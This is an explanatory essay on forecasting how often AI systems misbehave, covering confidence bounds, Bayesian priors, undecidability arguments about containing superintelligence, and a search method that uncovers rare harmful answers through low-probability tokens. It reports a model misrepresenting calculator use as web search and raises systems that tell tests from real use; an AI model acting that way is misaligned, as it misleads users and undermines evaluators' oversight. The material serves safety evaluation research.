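# Predicting the behaviour of advanced AI with stated error margins, and where such predictions fail

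## What a forecast with an error margin says about an AI system

A behavioural forecast for an AI system states in advance how often the system will do a particular thing, called the target behaviour, such as leaking a secret or ignoring a warning. The failure rate is the probability that the target behaviour occurs in one use drawn from a stated input distribution, which describes the situations the system meets and how often each occurs. Nobody can run a large language model on every possible input, so most forecasts extrapolate statistically from a sample of tests. They should come with an error margin, which is a range around the forecast and a claim about how often the true rate lies inside it.

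Suppose a model never shows the target behaviour in 10,000 tests, and its developer expects a million uses after release. The model may still fail during those uses. A model that fails once in 20,000 uses would pass all 10,000 tests about 60% of the time, and would then fail about fifty times in a million uses. Much higher failure rates can be ruled out, because a model that failed once in a hundred uses would have had practically no chance of passing every test. The statistics below give the highest failure rate, between those two, that remains plausible given the test results.

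### Where the chance comes from

Part of the chance lies in which input arrives. Another part lies in the model's answer. A language model computes a probability for every possible next token (a word or piece of a word), draws one at random, appends it and repeats, so the same query can get a refusal one day and a harmful answer the next. The probability that one given query produces the target behaviour is that query's elicitation probability. The failure rate p is the average of these over the input distribution:

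p = Σ (share of uses in which query x arrives) × (elicitation probability of x)

A failure rate of 1 in 10,000 can mean that every query carries a 1-in-10,000 risk, or that one query in 10,000 fails every time and the rest never do. The second case is much worse if someone can find out which query fails. In *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026) hold the prompt fixed and bound only the elicitation probability. They criticize earlier estimates for dealing with the choice of prompt but neglecting the randomness of the answer.

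Both kinds of chance appear in ordinary capability tests. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (2026), from the US standards institute NIST, describes two sets of reasoning problems on which a group of models averaged roughly 83%. On word problems about small tables, the models were fairly consistent on each question, and the variation was between questions. When judging whether arguments were valid, they were less consistent on repeated attempts at the same question. This sampling variation can be large. According to *evalci* (2026), which presents a software library for comparing test results, one model's scores on two runs of the same test can differ by more than the reported gap between two different models.

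The remaining source of chance is the forecaster's ignorance, which is not a property of the system. The system may have a definite failure rate that nobody knows. Some of this ignorance comes from testing only a finite sample, and some from not knowing whether the tests resemble real use or whether the labels are right. When a forecaster reports "a failure rate below 3 in 10,000, with 95% confidence", the rate averages over inputs and sampled answers, and the 95% covers the chance error from using a finite sample but not the doubt about the tests and labels.

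### The confidence bound

A confidence bound is a limit computed from test data by a procedure that is right in a stated share of repetitions. For a clean run the derivation takes three lines. If the failure rate is p, one test passes with probability 1 − p, and n independent tests all pass with probability (1 − p)^n. The higher the rate, the less likely the clean run. Now find the rate at which a clean run becomes a one-in-twenty event:

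(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n · ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −2.996. For small p, ln(1 − p) is very nearly −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

Statisticians call this the rule of three. With n = 10,000, the upper limit on the failure rate is 3 in 10,000, or 300 failures in a million uses. The true rate may be far lower. Even if it were at the limit, the actual count would vary by a few dozen above or below 300.

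Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, applied the rule to published series of keyhole operations in which no patient had lost a limb or died from an injured major blood vessel. The upper limit on the true risk ranged from 4 in 1,000 to 12 in 100, depending on the series. The same formula can give the number of cases needed to reach a chosen limit. *Two Conformal Constructions for Adaptive Within-Document AI-Text Screening* (2026), on software that flags machine-written passages, calculates that 2,995 human-written documents must pass without a false alarm before the 95% bound on the false-alarm rate drops below 1 in 1,000.

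People often confuse the confidence level with the highest acceptable failure rate. In *CORE-RL* (2026), on certifying control programs that have learned by trial and error, the confidence level concerns the uncertainty from a finite sample, while the highest acceptable failure rate expresses how much risk the deployer will tolerate. For the 10,000 clean tests, going from 95% to 99% confidence raises the ceiling on the failure rate only from 300 to about 460 per million, but cutting the ceiling tenfold at the same confidence takes ten times as many tests.

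When some tests fail, the usual textbook margin (the observed rate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors) serves badly, because it relies on a bell-curve approximation that breaks down for rare events. At zero failures it even gives a margin of zero width. The exact, or Clopper–Pearson, interval works from the binomial distribution itself. Its one-sided upper limit after k failures in n tests is the rate p at which k or fewer failures would have a probability of just 5%:

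P(X ≤ k; p) = 0.05, where X counts the failures in n tests

With k = 0, this is the equation already solved. One failure in 10,000 tests raises the upper limit from 300 to about 470 failures per million. The two-sided version splits the 5% between an upper and a lower limit, and after three failures in 10,000 tests it runs from roughly 60 to 880 per million. Nazeri and colleagues use the two-sided version. After a run with no failures, its upper limit is about 3.7/n instead of 3/n, so two correct reports of the same 10,000 tests can give upper limits of 300 and 370 per million.

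The 95% means that the procedure, repeated many times, produces limits that hold at least 95% of the time. It does not mean that this particular limit has a 95% chance of being right, though most people read it that way. *The fallacy of placing confidence in confidence intervals* (Morey, Hoekstra and colleagues, 2015) shows the difference with a deliberately silly procedure, which measures an unknown quantity twice and reports "anywhere from minus infinity to infinity" if the first reading is larger, and an empty range otherwise. The range contains the true value half the time, so this counts as a valid 50% procedure, yet anyone who sees the range knows whether it contains the true value. The clean-run bound is much more sensible, but the same logic applies. After 10,000 clean tests, either the failure rate is below 3 in 10,000 or the testers have had luck that comes at most one time in twenty,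 and they cannot tell from the bound which is true.

### The Bayesian credible interval

To say "there is a 95% probability that the failure rate is below a given value", a forecaster needs a credible interval. This requires an additional assumption, called a prior, which is a probability distribution over possible failure rates held before testing. The forecaster updates the prior on the test results using Bayes' rule, and the interval contains 95% of the updated distribution.

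In return, the forecaster gets a probability for the next million uses, which is what the developer asked about. A uniform prior treats every failure rate from 0 to 1 as equally likely. With that prior, after n tests without a failure, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate is about 3/(n + 1), almost identical to the confidence bound. If n is 10,000, the expected number of failures in the next million uses is about 100, and the probability of none is (n + 1)/(n + 1,000,001), or about 1%.

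But the answer depends heavily on the prior. The Jeffreys prior, another standard way of representing ignorance, puts more weight near 0 and 1. With it, the ceiling drops to about 190 per million, the expected count drops to 50, and the chance of a million with no failures rises to about 10%. Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*, conclude that neither prior is neutral when the data contain no failures. Both priors put half their weight on rates above 50%, which hardly anyone would believe of a medical procedure (or of a model close to release). Winkler and his colleagues advise using what one already knows. In their example, 167 patients receive a new X-ray contrast agent without a serious reaction. The rule of three puts the ceiling on the risk at 1.8%. A prior based on the old agent's known risk of 1.5 per 1,000 lowers it to 0.11%.

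They also warn against using a cautious upper limit in a further calculation, because it can make the final estimate of risk too low. In one screening programme, a newborn was the first to test positive, after about 13,000 correct negatives. Using the rule-of-three upper limit as the test's false-positive rate put her chance of having the disorder at 1.8%, while using the average of the updated distribution put it at 5.3%.

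The obvious source of a prior for a new AI model is its predecessor. Finding out whether the predecessor is a good source requires a record of past forecasts.

### The track record

A forecaster can also publish predictions without a theory behind them and later report how far off they were. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) did this at OpenAI in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. They replayed earlier real conversations with a new model (a method called deployment simulation), counted 20 kinds of misbehaviour, and compared the counts with what happened after release. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of a factor of 1.5. The largest error for the model GPT-5.4 was a factor of 21, for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses a browser tool as a calculator and presents this as a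 search. The forecast was 1.7 per 100,000, and the actual rate was 35.2 per 100,000.

In the same study, the previous model's misbehaviour rates, used unchanged, predicted GPT-5.4's about as accurately overall as the simulation did. But calculator hacking first appeared with GPT-5.1, and a forecast based on the known misbehaviours of GPT-5.1's predecessor would not have included it.

A track record has a major advantage over the other two kinds of statement because its errors include the effects of mismatched tests and changes in users, which the formulas assume do not occur. But it gives a weaker guarantee, since it reports how large the errors were on past models, and no theorem shows that they will be similar on the next one. This record contains sixty forecasts, forty of them made retrospectively, all for closely related models from one company. The same automated labelling procedure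 scored both the forecasts and the outcomes, so a misbehaviour it overlooks would be missing from both, and the forecast would still look accurate.

### What every such number assumes

The confidence bound and the credible interval both depend on four assumptions, and if any of them is false, the stated 95% can be meaningless.

An error margin applies only to the model and settings that were tested. Nazeri and colleagues sampled one model on one prompt at two temperatures (the setting that controls how randomly it chooses tokens). They saw no harmful answers at 0.7 and four at 1.0, so a bound computed at 0.7 does not apply at 1.0.

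The error margin assumes that the tests are independent. Suppose a team writes 500 scenarios, has a program paraphrase each into twenty versions, and sees no failures in the 10,000 tests. If the model behaves the same way on every version of a scenario, the tests give only as much information as 500, and the ceiling is 6,000 failures per million instead of 300. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) examined a reading test with many questions per passage and found that allowing for the shared passages tripled the standard error. The margin is also unreliable if a team keeps testing until it gets a clean result. If a model's true failure rate is 3 in 10,000, a team that repeatedly runs 10,000 new tests and reports only the first run without failures has a better than even chance of getting one within 14 attempts.

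The **same-distribution assumption** is that test cases and future uses are drawn in the same way from the same input distribution. Changes in users or products can break it. Williams and colleagues found that rates of misbehaviour often varied more during one model's deployment than between models, though changes to the model's standing instructions account for an unknown part of that variation. A system that can tell a test from real use also breaks the assumption, because its test inputs then differ from real ones in a way it can detect.

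The formulas treat the grader's labels as correct. The grader is the person or model that labels whether a response shows the target behaviour.

### Sound, black-box and white-box

A method is sound if its positive verdicts or bounds are never wrong when its assumptions hold. A 95% confidence bound is not sound in this sense, because it may be wrong one time in twenty even when every assumption holds.

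The lower bound that Nazeri and colleagues construct is sound. They treat all possible answers to a prompt as a tree that branches at each token, with a known probability on every branch. They also stipulate that once an answer is harmful, it stays harmful however it continues. Their program searches for harmful branches and adds up the probabilities of those it finds. This sum cannot exceed the true elicitation probability, so a poor search makes the bound weak but never false. The bound can show that a model is at least that dangerous, but deciding whether to release it requires an upper bound.

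To guide their search, they use the model's internal activations, the numbers the network computes on the way to an answer. This makes it a white-box method, which uses a system's weights and activations as well as its inputs and outputs. A black-box method, such as the run of 10,000 tests, uses only inputs and outputs.

There are roughly four views on whether such forecasts deserve trust. Some researchers hold that advanced systems are beyond reliable prediction, in part because no general algorithm can decide whether an arbitrary program will behave safely. Others think sampling is enough if the tests are numerous and come from the right distribution. Advocates of white-box methods answer that the most important failures are too rare to appear in a sample of practical size, so forecasters must use the network's internals. A fourth group, instead of trying to improve the forecasts, would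 have engineers build AI in a form that lets them prove a bound on its risk.

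## The case that advanced AI cannot be reliably predicted

Two arguments support the view that advanced AI cannot be reliably predicted. One comes from the theory of computation, where mathematicians have proved that no algorithm can answer certain questions about every program. The other is that if a system thinks better than its forecasters, they cannot work out its conclusions before it does. Both arguments are much stronger against claims of certainty than against probabilities with error margins.

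### The halting problem and Rice's theorem

A program halts if it eventually finishes. Some programs never do, and running one cannot show that it will never halt, because a program that has run for a year might finish in the next minute. In 1936 Alan Turing proved that no program can determine, for every program and every input, whether that program will halt on that input.

The proof assumes that a program, H, can always determine whether a given program halts on a given input, and derives a contradiction. Anyone with H could write another program, D, which takes a program's text, uses H to check whether that program halts when given its own text as input, and then does the opposite. If H outputs "halts", D loops forever. If H outputs "runs forever", D stops. When D is given its own text, H's output about D is therefore wrong either way, so H cannot exist. Computer scientists call this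 problem undecidable, meaning that no program can solve it for every case, though many individual programs are easy to judge.

In 1953, Henry Gordon Rice extended the result to almost any question about what a program does. A property is semantic if it depends only on which outputs a program gives for which inputs, and non-trivial if some programs have it and others lack it. Rice's theorem is that every non-trivial semantic property is undecidable.

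The proof shows that a method that could always answer such a question would also solve the halting problem. Take the property "answers every message politely". A program that never answers lacks it, and some program q has it. To find out whether a program X halts on an input w, build a new program that first runs X on w, discards the result, and then behaves exactly like q. If X halts, the new program is polite. If X runs forever, the new program never answers, so it lacks the property. Determining whether the new program is polite would therefore determine whether X halts on w. (If a program that never answers has the property in question, the same argument works with a q that lacks it.) The theorem doesn't cover properties of a program's text, such as whether it has more than a thousand lines, which can be checked by counting.

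### A program that does harm only if another program halts

Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2021), in *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained*, applied this reasoning to AI. They imagine a perfect checker, Harm(R, D), which takes a program R and its input D and returns "true" if running R on D would harm humans. For a superintelligent machine, D is the state of the world. They then construct a program called HaltHarm to defeat the checker:

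1. HaltHarm takes any program T and any input I.
2. It runs T on I in isolation, where T cannot affect anyone.
3. If T finishes, HaltHarm goes on to its next instruction, HarmHumans, an operation that does harm and takes a finite time. If T never finishes, HaltHarm never reaches that instruction.
4. HaltHarm therefore does harm exactly when T halts on I.
5. A checker that gave the right answer about HaltHarm for every T and I would solve the halting problem, so no such checker exists.

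They extend the argument from this program to a superintelligence by assuming that a superintelligent machine could simulate any program and that at least one of the machine's possible operations is harmful. They conclude that containment, meaning a control strategy that blocks the machine when it would do harm and otherwise lets it run, is incomputable.

They also use Rice's theorem to argue that people might be unable to tell whether a machine is superintelligent. Fox (2024) disputes this use of the theorem in *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines*, concluding that the theorem cannot in general settle whether an arbitrary machine has a trait such as being intelligent, contained or moral. But the HaltHarm proof does not depend on Rice's theorem, so it still holds for harm in the sense of executing HarmHumans.

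But the proof assumes that the program can run without a time limit. The checker must label it "harmful" even if T takes a trillion years to finish. With a time limit, the question becomes decidable. Running a program in isolation for a billion steps shows whether it reaches HarmHumans within its first billion steps. A failure rate concerns single uses, so as long as the developer caps the length of each use, every test ends and a grader can label the result.

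Alfonseca and colleagues leave room for approximate prediction. They point out that programmers make progress on other incomputable problems by accepting approximate solutions, and that in the best case a checker for harmful machines would have "an arbitrarily small, yet positive, error rate". An earlier version of the paper, *Superintelligence cannot be contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2016), omits this allowance, as does the headline of the Max Planck Society's press release, *We wouldn’t be able to control superintelligent machines*.

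### Why flipping coins does not help

Someone might hope to get around the proof with a checker that uses chance. Suppose a checker flips coins, always stops, and for every program gives the right answer with a probability of at least 2/3. Running it repeatedly and taking the majority answer would make errors as rare as anyone liked.

No such checker exists, because it could be converted into one that doesn't use chance. Each run of the checker follows a particular sequence of heads and tails, and a sequence of d flips has probability 1/2^d. A new program without coins can work through all the sequences, shortest first, and add up the probabilities of those that lead to each answer, "harmful" or "harmless". For example, if the checker makes two flips and answers "harmful" after three of the four sequences, the totals are 3/4 and 1/4. Only the right answer's total can exceed 1/2, and it eventually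 does, so the new program stops when a total passes 1/2 and reports that answer. The new program would always be right without using chance, and HaltHarm rules out such a checker.

This does not undermine the confidence bound, even though the bound also uses random draws and works for any program. Testers who run 10,000 timed uses are estimating how often the system fails within the time limit, which is a decidable question. In principle, they could answer it without sampling by working through every input and every possible answer. In practice, there are far too many to check, since with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, a single query has 10^5,000 possible answers of 1,000 tokens.

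The coin argument also applies only to checkers that must do well on every program, so it does not rule out a method that is right about 99.9% of the programs people write and wrong about the rest.

### Predicting one system instead of all of them

In *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), from Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), Jaime Sevilla and John Burden mainly argue that engineers need to predict the programs they build, not arbitrary ones. A program that prints "I am not dangerous" and stops, for example, is easy to predict. Formal verification, which means proving mathematically that a program meets its specification, has worked even for an operating system. They add that people can prove Pythagoras' theorem even though no procedure can prove or refute every mathematical statement.

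Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, who are themselves pessimistic about predicting AI, use calculators to make the same objection. People build reliable calculators even though no algorithm can decide whether an arbitrary program behaves like one, since a program might calculate correctly only if some other program halts.

Alfonseca and colleagues use the busy beaver problem to show how hard such problems are. A busy beaver is the program of a given size that writes the most symbols before it halts, and no algorithm can identify the busy beaver for every size. When they wrote, about 40 five-state programs were still unresolved. In 2024 an online collaboration, the Busy Beaver Challenge, settled the remaining cases and confirmed that a program found in 1989 is the five-state busy beaver. The example now supports the other side of the debate, because the five-state case was solved without a general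 method.

Alfonseca and colleagues assume that a superintelligence can run any program, and argue that predicting it would therefore mean predicting every program. Sevilla and Burden reply that engineers could build an AI that does not run arbitrary subroutines. They add that a person with pencil and paper can also carry out any program, yet people are predictable in principle, though hard to predict in practice, because they do things for reasons.

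Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that anyone who calls a system safe should have to prove it. They know of no reliable way to build a highly intelligent system that cannot run arbitrary programs, and they note that language models with an external memory can already run them.

It is fair to put the burden of proof there. But some things about a machine can be predicted even if it can run any program. A computer with no network connection can run any program that fits in its memory, but it cannot send an email. An engineer can establish this without knowing which programs it will run.

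Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024), in *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, accept that nobody can check an arbitrary model, and propose building models from parts that come with proofs. If every component in a finite set has the desired property, and the operations applied to them preserve it, then everything built from them has the property too.

A neural network with finitely many layers always halts, because each layer does a fixed amount of arithmetic. If its input is L bits long, a checker can try all 2^L inputs and submit each output to a judge function, which returns "true" if the output is acceptable. This makes the problem decidable, but the check is impractical because a 125-character message takes up 1,000 bits, and 2^1,000 is about 10^301. One proposal that needs less computation is to run the judge on each output during use and replace any output it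 rejects with an acceptable default.

An agent that calls a language model in a loop loses part of this guarantee. Each answer ends because the model's developer limits the number of tokens, but the loop may never end, and the judge has approved only single answers. Melo and colleagues therefore want the whole agent to reach a final state within a set number of steps, which a simple counter can enforce.

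This shows that proofs about particular designs are possible even though the general problem is undecidable. The value of such a proof depends on the judge. A judge that examines one output at a time might approve a harmless-looking piece of code and later approve a harmless-looking command that runs it. Melo and colleagues regard defining the judge as the main practical difficulty, and they stress that a system that always halts can be checked for alignment but is not necessarily aligned.

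### Finite machines and machines that change themselves

Strictly speaking, no real computer is subject to the halting problem. A machine with M bits of memory has only 2^M possible states, so if it runs without outside input for more than 2^M steps, it must have repeated a state and will loop forever. Melo and colleagues answer that checking one computer this way takes a much bigger computer, which then needs checking too.

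In *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, Gumbau Mezquita (2026) tries to extend the undecidability argument to finite machines, using a theorem that Boris Trakhtenbrot proved in 1950. In its modern form, the theorem is that no algorithm can list all the logical statements that hold in every finite structure. He concludes that no algorithm can certify a safety property across all possible finite hardware configurations, with no upper limit on size. He also states that the question is decidable for any one fixed configuration, although the computation may be impossibly long. A developer about to release one model on known hardware faces this decidable case.

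He considers them all because an AI that rewrites itself might turn into any of them. He represents self-modification as a rule that takes a program and returns its successor. He proves that, for a certain class of these rules, no algorithm can decide for every program whether it and its successor have the same safety status. From this he infers that even someone who knows the current version is safe has no algorithm for deciding whether the next version will be.

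That inference does not follow, and his own example of such a rule is a counterexample. In the example, a program counts as safe if it answers every input, and the rule replaces each program with one that answers no input except possibly 0, so no successor is safe. Anyone who knows that the present version is safe therefore knows, without any computation, that the next one will not be. The undecidability comes entirely from the difficulty of telling whether the present version is safe.

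A weaker conclusion does hold, which is that for some kinds of self-modification, no general checker can always determine whether a safe system's next version will also be safe. Suppose "safe" means answering 0 to question 0, and the self-modification rule makes the next version answer question 0 the way the present version answers question 1. The present version's answer to question 1 can depend on whether some other program halts, which no general method can always determine, so knowing that the present version is safe does not settle whether the next one will be.

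The theorem assumes that the successor's behaviour depends only on what the present program does, not on how it does it. AI systems probably do not change in this way. Training changes a network's weights, and two networks that give identical answers can behave differently after the same further training. Gumbau Mezquita also grants that the theorem may not apply if engineers allow only a small, fixed set of modifications. He concludes that only narrow AI can keep a permanent safety certificate, but this conclusion depends heavily on his definition of general AI, which includes unrestricted self-modification.

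He also argues against statistical testing. Suppose the tests at stage t are the inputs from 0 to t, and the system answers these correctly but fails on every larger input. It then gets a perfect score at every stage while failing on nearly all other inputs. The construction works only because the system's designer knows the tests in advance. If testers draw fresh cases at random from the input distribution, the confidence bound holds however the system was produced, though they would have to start again after each modification. A system that can recognise tests itself is a much more serious problem, which a later section discusses.

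### Sound, complete and fast

Agarwal (2026), in *No Certificate for Alignment*, argues that an alignment checker can have any two of three desirable properties, but not all three. The properties are soundness (it never approves a misaligned system), completeness (it approves every aligned system) and tractability (its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the model's size).

Part of the argument is that exact verification of ordinary neural networks is NP-hard, so every known method takes impractically long in the worst case. For architectures that can simulate any program, Rice's theorem makes the problem undecidable. The obstacle for deployed language models is running time because, as Agarwal notes, their fixed context window and finite numerical precision mean they do not strictly belong to that group.

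The rest of the argument is about information, and Agarwal illustrates it with a simple family of systems. Each has one parameter θ between 0 and 1. It outputs 1 for inputs above θ and 0 for all others, and it counts as aligned if θ is at most 0.05. A system with θ = 0.04 is aligned and one with θ = 0.06 is not, but they differ only on inputs between those two values. A checker that tests only other inputs cannot tell them apart. Any n test inputs leave a gap at least 1/(n + 1) wide, and two such systems can always differ only within that gap.

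The example proves less than it seems to. A white-box checker could read θ. Even a black-box checker needs only one test, at the input 0.05, where the aligned system outputs 1 and the misaligned one outputs 0. That test correctly sorts every system in the family except the one on the boundary. Agarwal gets the gap by placing the boundary between aligned and misaligned after the checker has chosen its tests, whereas a real checker would know where the boundary is. Large networks may well have no such test input, but for them Agarwal assumes that every finite set of tests leaves some aligned system indistinguishable from some misaligned one, and that the checker learns only by querying.

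Agarwal also ran a small experiment that shows how soundness limits a checker in practice. A network with 32 hidden units was trained to output at least 0.5 everywhere in a square region of inputs. The checker computed a guaranteed lower limit on the output over a whole area. It certified an area covering 49% of the region but returned no verdict for areas covering 64% or more.

The paper leaves open an alternative, which is the important part for forecasting. If a checker is allowed to approve a misaligned system with some small probability, a finite number of tests is enough. Agarwal places all current methods of evaluating alignment in this category. Their difficulty is practical, because evaluators measure a stand-in for alignment and nobody has the true measure to compare it with.

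### The self-prediction argument

Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that even for a single system, no algorithm can predict whether its behaviour will be safe if the system is intelligent enough. This conclusion is stronger than computability theory can establish.

A common reply to Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum is that knowing a system's goals may be enough to predict it. Nobody can predict the next move of AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human Go players, yet it is easy to predict that the move will help it win. They answer that people can find out an AI's goals only by predicting what it will do. A robot that has learned to find the red square in a maze may really have learned to prefer red floors, and may start painting the ground once someone gives it paint. They are right that appealing to goals doesn't remove the need to predict behaviour. But people expect AlphaGo to win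 because of its record, and this statistical forecast requires no theory of its goals.

Their main argument concerns deliberation, by which they mean weighing reasons for and against an action or belief:

1. No intelligent system can predict the result of its own deliberation with certainty.
2. If a safety-prediction algorithm existed for a sufficiently intelligent system, the system could use it to predict with certainty the results of those deliberations that affect how likely it is to act unsafely.
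3. Therefore no such algorithm exists.

They do not prove premise 1 but rely on its intuitive plausibility. To know where the reasons lead, one has to work through them. Someone with a perfect brain scanner might predict what a person will choose for dinner, but that person could not use the scanner's data to decide faster, because the calculation would take far longer than making the choice.

Premise 2 is that the algorithm's predictions would cover the results of the relevant deliberations, that a sufficiently intelligent system can use any procedure sufficiently simpler than itself, and that the algorithm has to be simpler than the system it predicts.

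The argument works best for predictions of a decision in full detail, but a safety forecast needs much less detail. A chess program cannot determine its next move before searching for it, but its programmer can prove that the move will be legal because the program searches only legal moves. That proof would not let the program end its search early. Similarly, one could know that a system will never take a certain kind of action without knowing which other action it will choose.

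The requirement that a predictor be simple is also questionable. Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum consider a predictor that is more complex than the system but not intelligent, and call its existence purely stipulative. The exhaustive check that Melo and colleagues describe is such a predictor, because it goes through every input, which takes an enormous amount of computation but no intelligence. This check is useless in practice, but the argument was supposed to show that no predictor is possible.

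Finally, the system could not apply the algorithm to itself without access to its own code or weights, which its developer could withhold. Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum consider this answer ad hoc, because nobody knows how to build a flexible learner that cannot learn one particular thing. But withholding the code or weights is much easier than making a system unable to learn something, though a very capable system might obtain them anyway.

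Their most important concession is that people predict their own decisions with high probability all the time. One of them can say with some confidence, without thinking it through, that he will not have ice cream for dinner. If premise 1 is about high probability instead of certainty, it is false and the argument fails. They accept that the argument does not rule out probabilistic forecasts. In a shorter restatement, *Taming the Fire of Intelligence*, Kuhn calls the argument inessential to their main point and relies on computability instead. One commenter replied that most people working on alignment had long ago given up on guarantees.

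Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that anyone who offers a probabilistic forecast instead must prove that it stays within a stated error margin, and must also answer the good regulator theorem. They know of no reliable method that meets the first demand for systems likely to be generally intelligent. The confidence bound has a proof, but the proof relies on the same-distribution assumption, which nobody can prove for a new system. A later section discusses whether high stakes require a provable margin.

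### The good regulator theorem

As Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum state the theorem, anything that controls a system subject to random disturbances must be structurally isomorphic to that system, meaning that the parts of one correspond exactly to the parts of the other. An overseer of an advanced AI would then have to be about as complex as the AI. It might also be just as dangerous, and people would have to predict the overseer first. Gumbau Mezquita reaches a similar regress through a different argument, that only a general AI could fully audit a general AI.

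What Roger Conant and W. Ross Ashby proved in 1970 is more modest. In their set-up, a disturbance puts a system into some state S, a regulator makes a response R, and the two together determine an outcome Z. Good regulation means that the outcome varies as little as possible. They measure the variation by its entropy:

H(Z) = −Σ p(z) · log p(z)

This is zero when the outcome is always the same and grows as outcomes spread out. The theorem is that the simplest optimal regulator makes one fixed response to each state of the system, so R = h(S) for some function h.

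Suppose a regulator sometimes responds to the same state in different ways, with different outcomes. If it instead always gave the response whose outcome is already more common overall, outcomes would be more concentrated and their entropy lower, so the original regulator was not optimal. An optimal regulator can therefore vary its response to a state only where the variation does not change the outcome, and the simplest optimal regulator always responds to a given state in the same way.

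Conant and Ashby called this function a model of the system, and they too used the word "isomorphic". But the function can assign the same response to many states. A thermostat has only two responses, on and off, for all the conditions a house can be in, and it is much simpler than the house. If doing the same thing in every state is optimal, a regulator that ignores the system satisfies the theorem. The theorem also applies only to the simplest optimal regulator, so it places no condition on one that is merely good enough.

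Moreover, a forecaster does not regulate anything. An opinion poll of 1,000 randomly chosen voters estimates a party's share of the vote to within about 3 percentage points, 95% of the time. The margin is practically the same for an electorate of 100,000 as for one of 100 million. The pollster does not model any voter's brain, though each is far more complex than the pollster's spreadsheet. Polls do go wrong when the people who respond differ from the people who vote. These errors come from a failure of the same-distribution assumption, and a more complex pollster would not prevent them.

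*Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem* (2021), by John Wentworth, gives a stronger result about when a regulator needs a real model. Wentworth criticised the original theorem for its weak notion of a model. In his version, the regulator has to store what it learns about the system before it knows which of many tasks it will face. If the range of tasks is wide enough, it must keep all the information that its observations give about the system's state.

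Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt proved in *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models* (2024) that an agent which performs well under a large enough range of changes to its environment must have learned an approximate causal model of that environment. In 2025 Richens and other co-authors proved a related result for agents that can achieve many different multi-step goals. An observer can reconstruct the probabilities with which such an agent's environment moves from state to state from the goals the agent chooses to pursue. The reconstruction is more accurate the better the agent performs and the longer the sequences of goals it can handle.

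These theorems could support part of the objection if the "environment" is itself an advanced AI. An overseer able to steer that AI reliably through a wide range of tasks would need a good predictive model of it, and such a model might be as hard to build and to trust as Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum fear. The theorems do not support the objection to forecasting. In each of them, the agent needs a detailed model because it must handle a variety of tasks or conditions, while someone estimating how often a system leaks a secret needs to get only one quantity right. Even an overseer that watches every action may need little more than the thermostat's two responses, in this case allowing the action or blocking it, although telling which actions to block can be very difficult.

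## The case for sampling: bounds on how often a system fails

Sampling lets testers bound a system's failure rate without understanding how the system works. They only need to draw cases fairly from the uses that matter and count the failures. Medical trials can likewise establish how often a drug causes a rash before anyone knows why.

As in an opinion poll, the margin of error does not depend on how complex the system is or how much more capable it is than its testers. The count also includes failures whose cause nobody suspected, as long as the grader recognises them as failures. A forecast based on a theory of how the model works can miss these failures, because the theory may leave out their cause.

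This argument is correct if the draws are fair, but even then testers can compute too narrow a margin or trust a grader that makes mistakes. Later sections discuss whether tests can match real use and how to forecast failures too rare to appear in a sample of practical size.

### Bounding a single prompt

To find queries that fail every time, which an average can hide, testers can bound each prompt's elicitation probability separately. The simplest way is to sample many answers to the prompt and compute the exact interval from the number of harmful ones. Nazeri and colleagues do this, and they add a search for harmful answers that are too unlikely to turn up in the sample. It explores the tree of possible answers in five steps:

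1. An unrestricted language model writes 64 harmful and 64 harmless answers to the prompt. The program records the tested model's activations on each answer and subtracts the harmless average from the harmful one. The result is a direction in the network's activations that goes with harmful text.
2. The program scores every partial answer it has found. The score is higher if the activations point in that direction and if the partial answer is more probable.
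3. It takes the partial answer with the highest score and adds the 10 or 20 most probable next tokens as new branches.
4. If the grader labels a branch harmful, the program adds that branch's probability to a running total and explores it no further.
5. After using half its computing budget, the program extends the most promising branches towards full length, always with the most probable next token.

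The running total is a sound lower bound. Each branch's probability is the exact product of its token probabilities, and the program stops exploring a branch once it is harmful, so it never counts the same answer twice. A misleading direction in step 1 can make the total too small but never too large.

Nazeri and colleagues tried this on three fairly small open models, with a budget of 1,000 generated tokens per run. In most of the experiments the grader was a word list, so "harmful" meant that the answer contained a listed term. These are the results at temperature 1.0 with ten branches per step:

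| Model and subject of the prompt | 95% interval from sampling | Sound lower bound from the search |
|---|---|---|
| phi-4, explosive ingredients | 0 to 26.4% | 2 × 10^−14 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, explosive ingredients | 0 to 5.2% | 4 × 10^−7 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, Wi-Fi hacking tools | 0 to 9.2% | 8 × 10^−10 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, bank robbery | 0 to 10.2% | 2 × 10^−8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, explosive ingredients | 0 to 6.4% | 1 × 10^−17 |
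| Llama 3.1 8B, bank robbery | 2.4 to 20.7% | 4 × 10^−9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, Wi-Fi hacking tools | 0.6 to 16.1% | 5 × 10^−16 |

In the first five cases, the search found harmful answers and sampling found none. In one experiment, the search found an odd token, "IAA", after which the model gave a harmful answer. The token was consistently among the ten most likely, but its probability was so low that ordinary sampling would almost never select it.

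But in the last two cases, where harmful answers were common enough to sample, sampling gave a lower limit millions of times higher than the search did. When a model can phrase a harmful answer in very many ways, each version has a tiny probability, so adding them up one at a time captures little of the total.

The upper limits come only from sampling, so they are statistical and not sound. They are also very loose, because 1,000 tokens allow only a few answers. For phi-4, the formula gives 26.4% after about twelve answers with none harmful. More sampling would lower that limit, but it would take around nine million answers with none harmful to bring the upper limit for Llama 3.2 3B's explosives prompt down to its sound lower bound of 4 × 10^−7.

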